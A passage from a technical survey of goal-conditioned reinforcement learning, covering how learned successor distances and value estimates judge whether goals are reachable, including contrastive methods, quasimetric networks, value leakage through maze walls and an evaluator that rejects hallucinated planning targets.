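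The discount factor γ determines how much the distance depends on travel time relative to the chance of arrival. Halving that chance adds log 2 to the distance, as much as 69 extra steps would add at γ = 0.99. At 0.999, the first two goals have distances of 0.10 and 0.93, so the certain goal is closer. At 0.9, the distances are 10.5 and 1.97, and the order reverses. As γ approaches 1, the distance approaches −log of the probability of ever arriving, which is the quantity needed to test reachability. But the average look-ahead also grows, from about 100 steps at 0.99 to about 1,000 at 0.999, and few recordings may be long enough for that.

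A theorem in *SUN* guarantees that if V is the average of γ^H under some policy, that policy's chance of arriving within n steps is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹. Either of the first two goals therefore has a more than 20% chance of being reached within 200 steps. A low V limits the chance of arriving within a few steps, but not the chance of ever arriving, as the 690-step trip shows. Each attempt that arrives within n steps contributes at least γⁿ to the average, so the chance of such an arrival is at most V/γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a V below 0.0036 means a less than 1% chance of arriving within 100 steps. Both bounds need the exact V, but an agent has only an estimate.

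### Learning the distance by telling futures apart

Contrastive learning estimates the successor distance without a model of the environment. From each recorded state s and action a, the training algorithm draws a later state g from the same recording, with nearer states more likely. It puts many such pairs in a batch and trains a network f to match each state and action with its own future. One half of the objective maximises, for each pair i,

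log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ],

and the other half matches each future with its past. With large batches, the best f is the logarithm of p(g | s, a) / p(g), up to a constant, where p(g) measures how common g is as a future in the data overall. Subtracting the score of s and g from the score of g with itself cancels p(g) and leaves the successor distance.

Myers and colleagues built two versions of this, which they call contrastive metric distillation (CMD). The one-step version trains a score of the form c(g) − d(s, a, g), where d is a quasimetric network, and then discards c. The two-step version first trains ordinary contrastive features, then fits a quasimetric network to the differences between their scores. In a simple navigation task where the recordings ran in only one direction, their agent reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best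 earlier method. With a simulated four-legged robot trained on varied data in the large AntMaze, the one-step version succeeded in 74.5% of attempts, plain contrastive RL in 54.1% and QRL in 51.5%. In a medium maze, the one-step version succeeded in 78.0% and QRL in 76.5%. The networks were all small, so the comparison may not carry over to larger ones.

For a goal that never follows s in the recordings, the correct score is minus infinity. Training lowers the score, but the gradient on a mismatched pair's score is proportional to that pair's share of the sum in the denominator, so it shrinks as the score falls. As in QRL, the distance ends up large but finite. The same happens for a reachable goal if the recordings contain no route to it.

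### TMD: from recorded habits to the best policy

The definition uses the best policy for each goal, but contrastive learning recovers the distance under the policy that produced the data. Suppose a recorded agent turned left at a fork on one pass in ten and reached the goal 10 steps later, and otherwise turned right and never reached it. The contrastive distance from the fork is 10 · 0.01005 + log 10, or about 2.40, the same as for a trip that always takes 239 steps, although an agent that always turned left would need only 10. A reachability test that uses this distance could reject goals that are easy to reach but that the recorded agent seldom visited.

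Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, correct for this with temporal metric distillation (TMD). TMD starts from the contrastive distance and treats each state-action pair (s, a) as a separate point. A quasimetric network enforces the triangle inequality between all these points, and training adds two conditions.

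Under the first, called action invariance, the distance from s to (s, a) is zero for every action, because the agent can choose any of them. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) is then at most d((s, a), g) for the best action. At the fork, this lowers the distance from 2.40 to 0.10, which is the distance for turning left.

The second condition passes such improvements back to earlier states:

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · average of exp(−d(s′, g)) over the possible next states s′.

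The average is over chance outcomes only, so the distance assumes that the agent chooses well but not that it gets lucky. For the jump that succeeds once in a thousand tries, the ideal TMD distance is 6.92, while the ideal version of QRL gives one step. To train on this condition, Myers and colleagues use the loss exp(d − d′) − d, where d′ is the target distance. Its slope depends only on the difference between d and d′, so a one-step error gets the same correction whether the goal is 10 or 1,000 steps away. This avoids the compression that affects discounted values.

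Myers and colleagues prove that the ideal procedure converges to the optimal successor distance if the data cover every state and action. With that coverage, a move missing from the data is impossible, which removes the ambiguity seen with QRL on MountainCar. The ideal procedure also approaches the optimum from above, so stopping early leaves distances too large and leads to reachable goals being judged impossible, rather than the reverse. Real data lack full coverage, though, and the implementation mixes the contrastive loss and the two conditions with a fixed weight. They choose that weight for each environment according to how much randomness and joining of recordings they expect. The learned distance therefore probably lies between the distance under the recorded behaviour and the distance under the best policy, but it is hard to say where.

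The tests used OGBench, including its "teleport" mazes, in which some outcomes are random. In the "stitch" data sets, the agent has to join short recorded trips into longer ones. These are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Point maze, teleport, stitch | Ant maze, teleport, exploratory data | Humanoid, medium maze, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMD | 29.3 | 49.6 | 68.5 |
| CMD | 15.7 | 0.2 | 64.8 |
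| Contrastive RL | 4.1 | 19.5 | 36.2 |
| QRL | 8.6 | 2.3 | 18.0 |
| Imitation of the data | 31.5 | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| GCIVL | 44.4 | 32.0 | 12.3 |

TMD beat contrastive RL and QRL by wide margins in both teleport mazes. In the point maze, though, it did worse than GCIVL, which fits a value network without a quasimetric, and slightly worse than plain imitation. A distance that is well defined under randomness does not seem to be enough for good control.

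### Learning from waypoints many steps ahead

TMD's second condition passes information back one step at a time, which is slow for distant goals. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take longer jumps. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), picks a waypoint w that lies k steps after s in the same recording and trains the distance towards

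exp(−d((s, a), g)) = average of γᵏ · exp(−d(w, g)).

It keeps action invariance and the quasimetric network but drops the contrastive loss. The waypoint is the next state with probability 0.1 or 0.2. Otherwise, k is random and often much larger than 1.

With long jumps, the target again depends partly on the recorded agent's habits. If the recorded agent took 50 steps to get to w when 10 would have been enough, the target uses 50. The theorem is correspondingly weaker than TMD's. With finitely many states and full coverage, it shows that the resulting policy does at least as well as the recorded one, but not that the distance becomes optimal. Zheng and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 without changing the method or the theorem.

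In practice the trade improved results. Over 19 OGBench data sets, MQE succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. HIQL, which plans through subgoals, succeeded in 18.7%, TMD in 13.0%, QRL in 9.8% and contrastive RL in 6.2%. In a giant maze for the humanoid robot, MQE's success rate was 26.5%, but it fell to 1.7% when every jump was 50 steps long and to 0% when every jump was a single step.

The hardest test was a new "colossal" maze, in which some trips take up to 4,000 steps and the recorded trips were only 4 metres long. MQE succeeded in 27.6% of attempts there, and no other method exceeded 0.5%. At MQE's discount of 0.995, a goal 4,000 steps away has a value of about two in a billion, which most value networks could not distinguish from zero. The corresponding successor distance is about 20, which a network can represent easily. Very distant goals are therefore much easier to separate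 from unreachable ones on this scale, provided the training gives unreachable goals distances well above 20.

Zheng and colleagues also tested MQE on a real robot arm, using recordings of single tasks such as putting one object on a plate. Given an image of the result, the arm placed one object in 12 of 15 trials, two objects in 10, three in 4 and all four in 2. None of the other three methods placed all four. These tests of CMD, TMD and MQE only used goals that the agent was supposed to reach.

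### Overestimation when episodes end in failure

In many tasks a fall or a collision ends the episode. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, show that contrastive RL then overestimates how well the agent can reach a goal. They start from the value that contrastive RL is meant to learn, here for a state and action x:

V(x, g) = Σₕ q(h) · P(the agent is at g after h steps and has not failed), with q(h) = (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹.

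Unlike the successor distance, this value also counts how long the agent stays at the goal. If failure is possible, the values of all goals together add up to less than 1. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σₕ q(h) · P(no failure within h steps),

which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. It is the chance that a randomly drawn future time comes before any failure.

A single recording with L states before the failure has a survival mass of 1 − γᴸ. Contrastive RL draws its positive examples only from those L states, which in effect divides each state's probability by 1 − γᴸ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies them by about 10.5 if the agent fails after 10 steps, by 1.6 after 100 and by 1.007 after 500. The factor is never below 1, so the average over recordings can only be too high, and probabilities from the shortest recordings are inflated the most.

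Suppose two actions both bring a robot to its goal on the sixth step. After the first action, the robot stays there indefinitely. After the second, it falls over after the tenth step. The true values are 0.951 and 0.047, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Contrastive RL raises the second value to 0.49, which reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1. Li and colleagues argue that this can keep the agent from improving, because early recordings are mostly short and end in failure, and the agent learns to repeat them.

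The bias multiplies existing probabilities, so a goal that never appears in the recordings keeps a value of zero. The bias therefore affects risky goals rather than impossible ones. For example, a goal that the agent can touch only right before falling looks much easier to reach than it is.

Li and colleagues correct the bias in two steps. During training of the score, they weight each example by 1 − γᴸ, which cancels the inflation of short recordings. The score still describes probabilities that add up to 1, so they also add log Z(x) when the agent compares actions. They estimate Z with a small separate network trained to predict whether the agent was still going at a randomly drawn future time. If an episode hits its time limit first, they count the agent as surviving, which they acknowledge can make Z too high.

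They compared the corrected method with a standard version on 12 simulated tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. To make failures more common, they reduced ground friction in the walking tasks and weakened the humanoid robot's joints. Average time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks, for example from 277 to 684 steps for a four-legged robot on open ground and from 8 to 474 for a humanoid among pitfalls. Nearly all of the gain came from log Z. On one humanoid task with smaller networks, the standard version spent 14 steps at the goal, the weighting alone raised this to 28, and log Z alone to 289.

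Log Z can steer the agent away from dangerous actions, but for a given state and action it is the same for every goal, so it cannot show which of two goals is out of reach. Surviving longer also did not always make the robot more likely to reach its goal. The share of episodes in which it reached the goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five. In the largest maze for the four-legged robot, that share fell from 62% to 52%, even though time at the goal rose from 122 to 371 steps.

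## Value estimates that ignore maze walls

Many agents learn a goal-conditioned value by bootstrapping instead of contrastive learning. Bootstrapping updates the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. Goal-conditioned implicit V-learning (GCIVL), which beat TMD in the teleport point maze, is a simple example. It learns its value the same way as *HIQL* (2023) but doesn't plan through subgoals.

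### Learning a value from the next value

GCIVL charges the agent 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The training algorithm takes a recorded move from s to s′ and a goal g, and moves the estimate V(s, g) towards a target:

target = −1 + γ · V(s′, g), or 0 if s is already the goal.

Information about a goal spreads backwards one recorded move at a time, so the estimate for a state 500 steps away depends on a chain of 500 other estimates.

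The algorithm relabels the goals. In a common setting, 20% of the new goals are the current state, 50% are later states from the same recording, and 30% are random states from the whole data set. The random goals let the algorithm join recordings, but some may be unreachable from s.

Recorded agents often choose badly, so GCIVL uses an asymmetric loss, called an expectile loss:

loss = w · (target − V(s, g))², where w = κ if the target is above the estimate and 1 − κ if it is below.

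With κ = 0.9, a target above the estimate counts nine times as much as one below it. If half the recorded moves from a state give a target of −10 and half give −50, the estimate settles at −14, compared with a plain average of −30. This is close to the value of the best recorded choice. But the loss doesn't separate good choices from good luck, so the estimate is also −14 if chance alone decides between the two outcomes. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), this optimism can make methods like GCIVL overestimate the value of goals that no recorded route reaches.

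To read a value as a number of steps, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use

d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ.

### Unreachable goals start out looking near

Suppose the agent is in a closed room, the goal is outside, and the recordings contain moves within the room. Every target is then −1 + γV, and the only value consistent with this is −1/(1 − γ), the correct value for an unreachable goal. But training takes time to reach this value. If all estimates start at 0, the goal looks n steps away after n rounds of exact updates, so it looks near early in training.

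If a recording stops at a state and no other recorded move leaves it, that state's value never gets an update. *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without discounting. Recorded moves lead from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to the goal. Another leads from s₁ to s₃, but none leaves s₃, so the value of s₃ may stay at its starting value of 0. The route through s₃ then appears to take one move, while the real route takes two, so the agent heads for the dead end. The values of s₁ and the states leading to it also become wrong.

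Ke and colleagues add a penalty that lowers the values of random goals, and use a quasimetric network to keep values from falling for goals that recorded moves connect to the state. But the penalty also lowers the value of a reachable goal if the recordings lack one link in its route.

### High values behind a wall

Values can also be too high because of how the network generalises. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this overgeneralization. They trained GCIVL on short recorded trips by a four-legged robot in a large OGBench maze and plotted the learned values across the maze. An ordinary network gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood in between. Two positions on either side of a thin wall have nearly the same coordinates, so a smooth function gives them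 nearly the same value unless training forces a sharp jump. QRL with its interval quasimetric network produced values that followed the corridors.

QRL differs from GCIVL in both its network and its objective, so Kang and colleagues swapped them:

| | Ordinary network | Interval quasimetric network |
|---|---|---|
| **GCIVL objective** | Values leak through walls | Much less leakage |
| **QRL objective** | Training is unstable and the values are unusable | Values follow the corridors |

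They conclude that QRL's advantage comes from its network, not its objective. The MountainCar results support this, but QRL's failure with an ordinary network is weak evidence for it. QRL's objective limits distance estimates only for single moves and relies on the network's triangle inequality to limit them for longer trips, so it was unlikely to work with an ordinary network. GCIVL with a quasimetric network also succeeded less often in mazes than QRL did, which suggests that QRL's objective helps there.

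In robot-arm tasks, by contrast, QRL succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving a single cube, compared with 53% for GCIVL with an ordinary network. Giving GCIVL a quasimetric network tended to lower its success on such tasks.

Kang and colleagues also saw the leak in two value-learning methods other than GCIVL, and in contrastive RL that scores goals by a dot product of embeddings. Contrastive RL that scores goals by the distance between embeddings showed little leakage, though its values had irregular local errors.

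Scoring goals by a distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee that the values account for walls. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn by practising in a U-shaped corridor, and its distance-based network gave high values across the wall. Where the straight line to the goal ran into a wall, the value tended to rise fastest towards the wall. Embeddings in hyperbolic space, where distances behave more like those along the branches of a tree, ranked long and short routes more reliably. Klein and colleagues also note that an earlier quasimetric version of contrastive RL did poorly in mazes.

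### A fix for walls that fails at ledges

Kang and colleagues propose a network called LAN, which uses one encoder a for states and another encoder b for goals:

V(s, g) = −‖a(s) − b(g)‖.

LAN and a plain symmetric distance between embeddings both leaked much less than an ordinary network. LAN does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so the improvement does not seem to come from the quasimetric property. One likely reason for it is that the same state embedding serves every goal. If training on any goal shows that two sides of a wall are far apart, their embeddings separate for other goals too.

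Their full method, LAVL, combines LAN with subgoals in the style of HIQL and was the best of nine methods on 20 of 22 OGBench data sets. These success rates, in per cent, separate the effect of the network from that of the subgoals:

| Task | GCIVL | GCIVL with LAN | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, medium | 72 | 88 | 96 | 97 |
| Ant maze, large | 16 | 52 | 91 | 92 |
| Ant maze, giant | 0 | 1 | 65 | 83 |
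| Moving one cube | 53 | 68 | 15 | 79 |
| Drawer, window and locks | 42 | 64 | 38 | 87 |

LAN helps on every task, but without subgoals it still fails in the giant maze. With short recorded trips in the giant maze, LAVL succeeded in 82% of attempts, HIQL in 2%, and GCIVL and QRL in none.

LAN has a weakness that these mazes don't expose, because the robot can usually go back the way it came. In the four-state world, where the drop from B to C is one-way, suppose LAN learns the correct distances from C to itself (0), from B to C (1) and from B to A (1). Straight-line distances between embeddings then require

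‖a(C) − b(A)‖ ≤ ‖a(C) − b(C)‖ + ‖a(B) − b(C)‖ + ‖a(B) − b(A)‖ = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

LAN must therefore place A within about two steps of C, although the agent can never return to A. It could make that distance larger only by getting one of the other three wrong. An interval quasimetric network can make the distance from C to A large while keeping the others small.

LAVL also penalizes recorded moves that change the value by more than a limit, which is always between 1 and 2. In the giant point maze, the penalty raised success from 35% to 95%. But with γ = 0.99, the drop from B to C should change the value of reaching A from −1 to −100. The penalty therefore discourages the sudden fall in value that would show the agent can no longer reach a goal.

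### A blocked goal that looks near

For a reachability test, overestimating the value of a blocked goal is worse than underestimating the value of a reachable one, which may only lead the agent to take a detour. Suppose a goal lies one metre away inside a sealed room. With γ = 0.99, its true value is −100, but an estimate that partly ignores the wall might be −20, which corresponds to about 22 steps. A threshold low enough to accept goals 100 steps away would also accept this one, and a threshold strict enough to reject it would reject most reachable goals.

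Some agents already compare such values with a threshold. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) turns GCIVL's value into a cost, and its agent pursues a target directly if the cost is low enough. A leaked value could therefore send the agent straight at a wall. If the cost is too high, the agent replaces the target with an intermediate one. After a fixed number of replacements, it pursues the latest target whatever its cost, so it would not refuse an impossible goal even if the estimate were correct.

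A quasimetric network protects against leaks only where the data show the effect of the wall. The triangle inequality rules out a short distance from s to g if some third state x is far from s but close to g:

d(s, g) ≥ d(s, x) − d(g, x).

If the network has learned from trips around a wall that x is 100 steps from s and 2 steps from g, the triangle inequality forces it to put g at least 98 steps from s. If g is in a sealed room, no such x exists outside it, because the agent can't get from g to any state outside. For an x inside the room, the inequality helps only if the network already puts x far from s. The inequality can spread a large distance to nearby states, but the first large distance has to come from training on states inside the room, for example through QRL's push or GCIVL's updates for random goals.

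The data may not have to show the same wall, though, if the network's input shows where the wall is. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) tests a learned cost on images of a ball in two rooms. Training used one position of the wall and its doorway. The paper shows maps for two of the four new layouts, and in both the cost still broadly followed the length of the legal route. Every layout had a doorway, so the test doesn't show what cost the network would give a goal in a sealed room.

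### Ordering errors at long range

Bootstrapped values can also be wrong about which of two states is nearer to a goal. Ahn and colleagues collected near-optimal paths of 250 to 2,000 steps through OGBench mazes. They then compared each state with one further along the path, 25 steps later for the four-legged robot and 100 steps later for the humanoid. The later state is always closer to the goal, so its value should be higher. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it was not, for HIQL's value and for their own method, OTA:

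| Training data | HIQL, wrong order | OTA, wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, exploratory | 25% | 3% |
| Ant, giant maze, short trips | 9% | 6% |
| Humanoid, large maze, short trips | 24% | 11% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short trips | 29% | 6% |

Random ordering would be wrong half the time. These averages include states near the goal, where HIQL's values were accurate, so its error rate far from the goal is probably higher. Ordering states well along the correct path is also not enough to reach the goal. In the giant ant maze, HIQL ordered 91% of the pairs correctly but reached the goal in only 2% of attempts. The measure excludes states off the path, where a leaked value may attract the agent.

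A simplified model in a 2026 paper by Ke and colleagues shows why an agent has more trouble ranking points by their distance to a faraway goal. The agent compares a point k steps closer to the goal with one k steps further away, and the typical error of each estimate grows with the distance. If that error is 10% of the distance and k is 25, the agent picks the wrong point in about 0.03% of comparisons when the goal is 100 steps away, 36% at 1,000 steps and 46% at 4,000, approaching 50% as the distance grows further.

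OTA shortens the chain of estimates by updating each value from a state n recorded steps later and counting those n steps as one. With n = 20, a trip of 2,000 steps needs about 100 updates in sequence. Raising HIQL's discount factor to cover the same range did not have this effect, and left 21% to 28% of comparisons wrong. Kang and colleagues found that higher discount factors quickly made the ordering worse for GCIVL with an ordinary network, sometimes until it was nearly random. Yet they argue that the giant mazes need a factor above 0.995, because otherwise the reward signal hardly reaches distant states. OTA reduces these errors, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that its values are still not in the right order for every state and goal.

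*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) avoids long-range values by connecting landmark states in a graph and adding up short-range values along the shortest path. If the graph contains no path to the goal, the distance is infinite, which is correct for an unreachable goal. But a gap in the recordings could also leave a reachable goal without a path, and a single false link through a wall would make everything behind it look reachable.

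## An evaluator trained to reject impossible targets

Landmark graphs consist of states that an agent has visited, but some agents plan through intermediate targets that a generative network proposes, and some of these targets do not exist. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) explained in *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making* how such agents come to chase targets they can never reach. They later revised the paper as *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, which adds a separate network, the evaluator, to estimate whether the agent can reach a target. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a fuller account.

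A hallucinated target is one the agent cannot reach, either because it is nonexistent or because it is blocked, meaning it exists but cannot be reached from the current state.

### How an impossible target spoils a plan

A planner of this kind rates a target by what would follow from pursuing it:

value of the target = rewards on the way + γᵏ × value of the state where the attempt ends,

where k is the number of steps the attempt lasts. If the target is impossible, the attempt ends somewhere else, but a planner that trusts the target still uses the value of the target itself.

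In the grid game with the sword and the shield, the agent has to collect both items and then reach a monster that guards the reward. Lava covers part of the board, and stepping into it ends the episode. Suppose the agent already holds both items and the safe route to the monster takes 40 steps. The generator proposes a position enclosed by lava that looks 3 steps away from the agent and 5 steps from the monster. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the plan through this position seems to be worth about 0.92 and the safe route only 0.67, so the agent heads for the lava.

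In this game, about 3% of the generator's targets did not exist and about 5% were blocked. Even these low rates can do harm, because a planner compares many targets and favours those that look best. Skipper, one of the agents tested, keeps 24 candidates per plan in this game. If each had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, 86% of plans would include at least one impossible target.

The generator proposed far fewer blocked targets when it learned only from later states in the same recording than when it also learned from earlier states or other episodes. But Zhao argues that generative networks cannot generalise without sometimes hallucinating, so the agent also has to screen their output.

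### From a state and a target to a rejection

The evaluator takes the agent's state s and a target g. It also needs a test for whether a given state counts as reaching g, which in a grid game is a simple comparison. The evaluator outputs a histogram with 16 bins. The first 15 bins give the probability that the agent first reaches g after exactly 1 step, 2 steps and so on. The last bin holds the remaining probability, that the agent arrives later or never. The sum of the first τ bins is the probability of arriving within a budget of τ steps, so a single network works for every budget up to 15 steps.

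The evaluator learns from recorded moves. When the agent moves from s to s′, training changes the estimated number of remaining steps, D, according to

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without reaching it. Otherwise, D(s′, g) is the evaluator's own histogram for s′, assuming the agent continues with its current policy. Adding 1 shifts this histogram one bin to the right.

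When the target is impossible, no move ever supplies the 0. In the four-state world, an agent at C whose target is A, at the top of the ledge, stays at C whatever move it makes. Each exact update therefore shifts the probability one bin to the right, and after 15 updates all of it is in the last bin. The estimate has then reached its final value, whereas GCIVL's estimate gets closer to its final value without reaching it.

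An impossible target therefore gets a known output, much as it would with the distance limit in MadDist. However, a target 20 steps away gets the same histogram as one the agent can never reach. This matters little for intermediate targets, because the agent can reach a distant place through several short trips. But a user's goal may well be more than 15 steps away, and an evaluator with 16 bins could not distinguish it from an impossible one.

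How the output leads to a rejection depends on the agent:

- Dyna, an agent that learns partly from imagined moves, discards a move if the evaluator gives the imagined next state less than a 5% chance of following in one step.
- Skipper connects its candidate targets in a graph and weights each connection by the expected discount. It converts the histogram into a discount, which should be 0 for an impossible target, so the target drops out of the plan.
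- LEAP searches for the shortest sequence of subgoals leading to the final goal. A very large distance to any one subgoal makes the whole sequence unattractive.

After a rejection, the agent can ask the generator for another target or explore at random.

When a target does not exist, the evaluator has to reject the trip to it, because training cannot correct the estimate for the trip onwards. As Zhao and colleagues point out, no recorded move starts from a nonexistent state. In the lava example, the estimate of 5 steps from the enclosed position to the monster may stay wrong forever, and only the estimate of 3 steps from the agent to that position can improve.

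### Why more recordings do not help

The learning rule can push the estimated distance to an impossible target towards infinity only if that target appears in training. Hindsight relabelling leaves out most such targets, even when it also takes targets from earlier in the same recording.

In the sword game, the agent cannot drop the sword or the shield, so no episode includes both a state where it holds only the sword and a state where it holds only the shield. Recorded episodes therefore never pair an agent holding only the sword with a target where it holds only the shield, no matter how many episodes are recorded. They also never include states that don't exist in the game.

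In most of the evaluator's training pairs, a target two squares away takes about two steps to reach, so the evaluator is likely to predict a short distance even when a target two squares away is impossible to reach. Zhao and colleagues call such errors delusions because more training on the same kind of data cannot remove them.

Short recordings create a related problem for reachable targets. If each episode covers only a small part of the board, the evaluator never trains on distant pairs and must extrapolate to those too.

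### Training on targets the agent never reached

Zhao and colleagues add two relabelling schemes. The first, "generate", replaces the target of a recorded move with one that the generator produces at that moment. The evaluator therefore trains on the same sort of target it will evaluate during planning, including nonexistent ones. Running the generator during training takes extra computation.

The other scheme, "pertask", picks any state the agent has visited on the same board, in any episode. It can pair a state from an episode where the agent found the sword first with a target from an episode where it found the shield first. This adds blocked targets and distant reachable ones, but no nonexistent ones.

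Neither scheme needs labels. Yang and Pajarinen had to assume what share of random pairs was reachable, but the evaluator can learn reachability from the recorded moves. If some of those moves lead to the target, reaching it puts probability into the early bins, and later updates pass that probability back along the route. If none do, the probability gradually moves into the last bin.

The evaluator would still treat a route missing from the data as nonexistent, as QRL does. This mattered little in the tests because the agents practised heavily in small worlds. A 12-by-12 board has at most 576 states, counting the four combinations of items, and the agents took 1.5 million steps on 50 boards, or about 52 steps per state.

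The added targets also leave less training time for nearby reachable ones, which matter most for choosing the next move, so by default, half the targets come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator.

### Results in two grid games

Zhao tested the evaluator with Skipper and LEAP in the sword game and in a simpler game where the agent always holds both items. No target can be blocked in the simpler game, so the only impossible targets are nonexistent ones. The agents trained on 50 boards and were tested on 80 new ones, 20 at each of four lava densities. In the sword game, they started each new board without either item and as far from the monster as possible. Each result is an average over 20 training runs.

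With the default mix, Skipper's distance estimates had much smaller errors for both nonexistent and blocked targets than those of the original agent, which learned its own estimates. It also chose both kinds of impossible target less often and succeeded more often on new boards. The best training mix varied:

| Agent and game | Best against nonexistent targets | Best against blocked targets | Highest success on new boards |
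|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper, sword game | Same episode + generator | Same episode + other episodes | Same episode + other episodes |
| LEAP, sword game | Both mixes with generated targets | Both mixes with other episodes | Same episode + generator |
| Skipper, simpler game | Same episode + generator | No such targets | Same episode + generator |

Blocked targets were Skipper's main difficulty in the sword game, so the mix that best exposed them also gave the highest success. Generated targets served the same purpose in the simpler game, though even the original Skipper did well there.

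LEAP doesn't fit this pattern. It succeeded most often in the sword game with generated targets, although the mixes with targets from other episodes were better at keeping blocked targets out of its plans. Zhao suggests that generated targets made LEAP's distance estimates more accurate for reachable subgoals, since most of what the generator proposes is reachable. Part of the rise in success therefore comes from better planning among possible targets, so the rise does not measure how well an agent rejects impossible ones.

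LEAP also depends more on the evaluator than Skipper does. It commits to a single sequence of up to three subgoals, and one impossible subgoal ruins the sequence, whereas Skipper can fall back on other candidates. LEAP failed so often on the full-size boards of the sword game that the comparison became uninformative, so its results for that game come from 8 by 8 boards. The extra training targets improved LEAP's success much more in the simpler game than in the sword game.

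Zhao relates these results to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Rejecting impossible targets prevents one form of it. But the evaluator only estimates whether the agent can reach a target, so it would not stop the agent from pursuing a reachable target that the user doesn't want.

### Rejecting imagined experience

Dyna, by contrast, uses its generator to update values between real moves. It starts from a state it has visited, predicts the next state with a learned model, and moves the visited state's value towards the predicted state's value. If the predicted state is impossible, its value is whatever the network outputs, and the agent never visits the state to correct it. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour et al. (2024) found evidence that updates towards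 simulated states can mislead an agent in this way. Their version of Dyna avoids such updates by predicting which states could have come before a real one.

Zhao and colleagues keep the usual direction and cancel the suspicious updates. Earlier researchers had shown that this helps when an oracle with perfect knowledge of the game picks the updates to cancel. When the learned evaluator picked them instead, Dyna performed significantly better on its training boards in both games, and its values in the sword game were closer to optimal.

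The evaluator's task is easier here than with Skipper or LEAP. If each action has only one possible outcome, the correct probability that a proposed state follows from an action is either 0 or 1, so a threshold of 5% leaves a wide margin for error. If the evaluator rejects a state by mistake, the agent misses only one imagined update.

The one attempt outside grid games used DreamerV2, an agent that learns from long sequences imagined by a world model, on Atari video games. DreamerV2 represents states as lists of numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so checking for an exact match can't show whether the agent has reached a target. Zhao and colleagues counted two states as the same if their numbers were close, relative to how much those numbers usually vary, and if the agent predicted similar values and rewards for both. The evaluator then checked whether each imagined state could follow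 from the one before it and whether the agent could reach it from the real starting state.

After 100,000 interactions, the gain over the original agent was negligible. Zhao and colleagues think DreamerV2's representations had not settled early enough for the evaluator to learn from them. They think longer training would show a difference, but they lacked the computing power to check.

### Targets that stand for several states

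When a target covers a set of states, some members may be reachable and others not. Zhao and colleagues prove that the unreachable members make no difference:

P(the agent reaches g within τ steps) = P(the agent reaches g₋ within τ steps),

where g₋ is the set g without its unreachable members. The agent reaches a set when it first enters any member, and it never enters an unreachable one, so the time of arrival is the same for both sets. A set is therefore infeasible only if every member is infeasible.

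This is useful because we may not know exactly which states an embedding stands for. Many nonsensical states could match it, but they don't matter as long as at least one reachable state matches too. A positive answer therefore means only that some matching state is reachable, which may not be the one the agent expected. For example, if a target stands for "a cup on the plate", whether red or blue, and the table holds only a blue cup, the target is feasible even if the agent proposed it because it expected the red cup.

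Zhao tested the evaluator on sets by counting a target as reached when the agent was in the target state or within one step of it, which gives sets of up to five states. The recordings came from an agent moving at random, because agents that planned with these larger targets performed too poorly. Adding generated targets and targets from other episodes significantly reduced the errors in the sword game for reachable, nonexistent and blocked targets. Results in the simpler game were similar.

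The sets in this test mixed reachable states with nonexistent ones, but not with blocked ones. Neighbouring positions normally share the same items, so if one state in a set requires the agent to be without the sword, the others do too. The test also measured only the accuracy of the estimates, not whether they led to better plans.

### The cost in good targets

Zhao measures the average error in estimated distance for reachable targets, which doesn't show how often the evaluator wrongly rejects them. An error of three steps can push a target 14 steps away into the last bin, but it doesn't change the decision for a target 5 steps away. The rejection rate reported for Dyna doesn't show how often good targets are rejected either, because it counts good and bad targets together.

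The distance errors show a trade-off. In the sword game, training on targets from other episodes made Skipper's estimates more accurate for distant reachable targets. But when Skipper trained only on targets from other episodes, its estimates for nearby reachable targets became less accurate, and it succeeded less often on new boards. Adding generated targets seemed to make Skipper's estimates for reachable targets worse, but it made LEAP's much better.

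The evaluator's estimates, like contrastive distances, depend on the policy used. Here that is the agent's current policy, so the evaluator may reject targets that a better policy could reach. Zhao also computes the correct distances under the current policy, so such a rejection would count as correct in the tests. Rejecting these targets suits an agent choosing its next subgoal, but it would give the wrong answer to a user who asks whether a goal is possible at all.

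### Impossible targets from other sources

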